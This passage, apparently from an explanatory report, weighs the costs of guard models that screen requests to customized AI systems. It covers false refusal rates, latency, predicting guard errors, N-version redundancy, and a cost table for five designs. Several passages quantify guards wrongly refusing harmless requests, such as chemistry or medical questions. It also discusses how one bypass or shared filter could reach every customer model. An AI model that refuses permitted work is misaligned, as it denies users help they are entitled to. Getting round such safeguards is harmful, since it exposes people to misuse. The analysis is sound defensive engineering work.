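The refusal rate also fell, by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, when Cunningham and colleagues measured both the old and new designs. The larger apparent drop, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% in 2026, compares figures that measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals when Sharma and colleagues added the guards, measured on 5,000 real conversations, so it amounts to about 19 conversations. The 0.05% is the share of all requests that the new system flagged during a month, including any it was right to flag.

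The rate also depends on what the guards are meant to block. Sharma and colleagues used a similar method with different rules and got a false refusal rate of about 1.74% on real traffic. The chemical-weapons guards increased refusals more on harmless chemistry questions than on traffic in general. A few customers, such as a pharmacy or a chemistry tutor, can therefore have a high false refusal rate even when the average is low.

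### What falling prices change

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The fall is fastest just after a model first reaches that score and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. At either rate, an extra guard that seems expensive today could soon be cheap to run.

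The percentage overhead may not change much, though, because the protected model gets cheaper as well. If attack costs also fell 13-fold, an attacker who can afford 720 tries per harmful request today could afford more than 9,000 a year later, and the provider might need a better guard to maintain the same protection. Cheaper computing also doesn't help users whose harmless requests go unanswered.

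### Delay

The delay a guard adds depends on when it runs. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a safeguard that checks each token as the model writes it. On a model with 8 billion parameters, this safeguard added about 2.3 milliseconds per token, or nearly a second for a 400-token answer.

A guard that runs at the same time as the model may add no delay. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), all the guards tested reached a decision before the model finished its 200-token answer. But Llama Guard used a second graphics processor and about 140 GiB of memory. When it shared capacity with the model, the system could handle eight guarded requests at once instead of 16 unguarded ones. The paper concerns encrypted text, so its memory figure may not be typical. At two bytes per weight, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter guard take up about 16 GB.

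Two-stage checks delay some requests much more than others. *Gate AI* (2026), apparently the developer's own benchmark, reports a median delay of 53 milliseconds. About 10% of requests need a second step, and the slowest 5% take at least 571 milliseconds. Half a second is tolerable in a chat, but such delays could add up for an AI agent that needs a check before each of 50 actions.

### CorrectGuard: predicting when a guard is wrong

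A provider might get a cheaper second check by predicting the first guard's mistakes. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested this with three guards. They ran each guard on 13 public datasets, recorded whether each decision was right, and trained a second model to predict this from the text and the guard's decision. They always tested the predictor on a dataset it hadn't trained on, because customers' requests also differ from training data.

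One of the cheaper versions converts the text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and feeds it to a small neural network. Faulkner and colleagues measured its benefit as

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy of the predictor} - \text{accuracy of the guard}$$

The guard's own accuracy is the right baseline because someone who always trusted the guard would be right that often. Granite Guardian was right 58% of the time, and the predictor made 144 more correct judgments per 1,000 than that baseline. GPT-OSS-Safeguard was right 69% of the time, and the predictor made only 12 more per 1,000. The predictor found 29% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's errors, and nearly half of its warnings about that guard were false.

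A more expensive version uses GPT-5.4 to assess each decision, guided by ten examples. It gained 0.12 to 0.14 even on the stronger guard, so a good guard's errors aren't inherently unpredictable. But it calls a large model for every decision, and a provider willing to pay for that could instead use the large model as a second guard.

The predictors were better at ranking decisions than at estimating how likely each was to be right. Their stated confidence was off by at least 20 percentage points on average. If a provider accepted only the most trustworthy decisions and allowed a 10% error rate among them, the best predictor would let it accept about 36% of the decisions made by Qwen3Guard, the third guard. The other 64% would need a stronger check, compared with 5.5% of traffic in Anthropic's system. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer attacks than these datasets, so the share needing a stronger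 check would probably be lower in practice. *CorrectGuard* is a form of tailored diversity because the predictor learns where one guard tends to fail, but the embedding version adds little where that guard is already good.

### Building and testing several versions

The traditional estimate, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?*, is that producing $N$ independent versions of a program costs around $N$ times as much as producing one. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes costs and savings that could raise or lower the total, but doesn't give a multiple.

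Building several versions takes extra coordination. In a NASA experiment with 20 versions, each team asked the coordinator an average of 150 questions about the specification. A later project reduced this to 11. But testing gets easier, because engineers can run the versions on the same inputs and investigate wherever the outputs differ. In one project, this method found 31 of 33 distinct faults. A provider with two guards could similarly send human reviewers only the requests on which the guards disagree, though this would not catch requests that both guards miss.

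Bishop also warns that extra versions can't fix a faulty specification. In a German experiment with reactor software, specification mistakes caused 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Separate guards built from one list of forbidden topics would likewise share any gap in it. For the NASA programs, Bishop reports that groups of three failed on average only a quarter as often as single versions.

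Human testing may be the largest burden of adding guards. People spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break Anthropic's first prototype and about 1,700 on its 2026 system. Testing four guards as thoroughly as the 2026 system would take nearly 7,000 hours. Splitting the training budget could also weaken each guard, since Sharma and colleagues found that guards caught more attacks when they trained on more data. Their method makes new variants easier to produce, because a language model generates the training examples from written rules. But if the provider uses the same generator for all four guards, they may all miss the kinds of attacks that its examples don't cover.

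Tailoring also takes ongoing work. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber fits a guard to each of its AI agents. A language model reads the agent's code and drafts a list of permitted requests. The guard then monitors real traffic without blocking anything, so that engineers can add legitimate requests missing from the list. They have to revise the list again whenever the agent gets new tools or abilities.

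This reduced wrongly approved messages from 25.0% with a generic guard to 4.7%. Much of the improvement came from catching requests outside the agent's job, where detection rose from 57.3% to 93.5%. Refusing medical questions makes a ride-booking assistant more useful to Uber, but the figures don't show an equally large gain against serious misuse.

### Does AI-written code make extra versions cheap?

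*Reliability via N-version programming?* argues that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing programs, which makes it practical to produce many versions. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested the idea by repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to generate 69 programs. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, so about 30% of the attempts were unusable.

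At least two programs still failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Ron and colleagues also compared pairs of programs that each failed at least once. Using different agents reduced the share of pairs that failed on exactly the same inputs only from 65% (34 of 52) to 55% (87 of 158). Many programs made the same geometric mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

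Majority votes among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence that voting is useful. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of all failures. Without it, the average single program would have failed 173 times, so much of the benefit of voting came from outvoting that program. None of the 11 accepted programs written by OpenAI's Codex failed on any input. On this task, a customer would have done better with a single Codex program than with an average group of three, but nobody could have known that without extensive tests.

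Versions written by similar models thus make some different errors, but not nearly enough to treat the versions as independent. The result applies only indirectly to guard models, whose behavior comes from training rather than written code. AI-written code could help more directly with rule-based safeguards. In Yang's experiment, rules and AI judges missed mostly different actions, while judges from different companies missed many of the same ones. Adding inexpensive AI-written rules to an existing guard may therefore give more protection than adding a second guard of the same kind, at least against attackers who don't know the rules.

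### Repairing several variants

No published work seems to measure the cost of repairing several guards instead of one. The nearest evidence concerns layers that interfere with one another. *DefenseComposer* (2026) describes combinations of AI-agent safeguards that had to be repaired by hand. Sometimes one safeguard removed information that the next one needed. In other cases, the safeguards ran in the wrong order or one blocked too much. Checking 12 such cases took 40 test runs, but the number of runs is a poor measure of the engineers' time.

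Maintenance work probably grows faster when guards are stacked in layers than when each guard protects a separate group of customers. Four separate guards don't interact, so a new bypass requires at most four repairs. In a stack, a change to one layer can affect all the others, and the number of pairs to retest rises from one with two layers to 21 with seven.

### Five designs at 10 million requests a day

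The example below puts these costs together for a provider with 1,000 customized models. All of its inputs are assumptions:

- The models receive 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Of those, 100 concern the gravest risks, such as chemical weapons.
- Each general guard misses 5% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 0.5% of harmless ones. Recalibrating it for each customer lowers the false refusal rate to 0.3%.
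- Two unlike layers have a failure correlation between 0.1 and 0.3. Either can refuse a request on its own, and they wrongly refuse different harmless requests.
- A topic filter sends 200,000 requests a day, including all 100 of the gravest, to a specialized second guard. It also misses 5% of harmful requests, but wrongly refuses 2% of the harmless ones it checks, because these are harder to judge.
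- A million guard checks cost $100.

| Design | Guard checks a day | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests missed | What the provider must build and repair | Models that one bypass can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared safeguard | 10 million | 50,000 | 50 | One guard | 1,000 |
| One shared safeguard, recalibrated per customer | 10 million | 30,000 | 50 | One guard and 1,000 sets of settings | Up to 1,000 |
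| Four safeguards divided among customers | 10 million | 50,000 | 50 | Four guards | 250, or more if it transfers |
| Two unlike layers for everyone | 20 million | Up to 100,000 | 7–17 | Two guards and their interaction | 1,000, but only if it beats both |
| A second layer only for the gravest risks | 10.2 million, plus the filter | Up to 54,000 | 46–47, including 1–2 of the gravest | One general guard, one specialized guard and a filter | 1,000, but for the gravest risks only if it beats both |

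Running the second layer for everyone costs an extra $1,000 a day in computing. If computing prices fall 13-fold in a year, that drops to $77, and a fivefold fall brings it to $200. The additional 0.5% of false refusals would still leave up to 50,000 more requests a day unanswered. If one in 100 of these leads to a $5 support call, the calls cost up to $2,500 a day, compared with the original $1,000 for computing.

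This second layer stops 33 to 43 more harmful requests a day and wrongly refuses roughly 1,200 to 1,500 harmless requests for each one. If the provider could calibrate the layers together and keep the additional refusals to 0.05%, the second layer would wrongly refuse only 5,000 harmless requests a day. If the layers interact badly, as they did in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, which had a false refusal rate of 0.83, it could wrongly refuse more than 50,000.

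One shared safeguard is enough for minor harms, such as profanity, where a brief failure across all customers would be embarrassing but not dangerous. Recalibration mainly helps customers such as the clinic, whose requests are unusual but legitimate. It does little against a common-mode failure because all the customers still depend on the same weights.

Dividing four guards among customers helps against fraud and other harms that grow with the number of compromised models. It also limits the damage from a faulty update, which would reach 250 models instead of 1,000. The daily totals in the table don't improve, since each request is still checked by only one guard. The main drawback is the extra work of building, testing and repairing four guards. For harms that need only one success, dividing the guards may increase the risk, because getting past the weakest one is enough.

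Giving every model two different guards is the strongest option for harms that are both serious and widespread, if customers can tolerate the refusals. It protects well against an update that makes one guard too permissive. But it is worse than a single guard when an update makes one block too much, because either guard alone can stop service for all 1,000 models.

For dangerous technical knowledge, where one success can cause most of the damage, the specialized second layer makes better use of refusals. Under these assumptions, it reduces missed requests of the most serious kind from five a day to one or two, while adding up to 4,000 refusals instead of 50,000. Those refusals would mostly affect customers in fields such as medicine and chemistry, who may need a way to appeal or to verify their users.

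Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI already uses a similar arrangement, in which a light topic filter selects content for a more compute-intensive check. Like Anthropic's probe, the filter can become a weak point that all the customers share. The provider should therefore set the filter to send on too much rather than too little, which uses some extra computing but doesn't by itself cause refusals.
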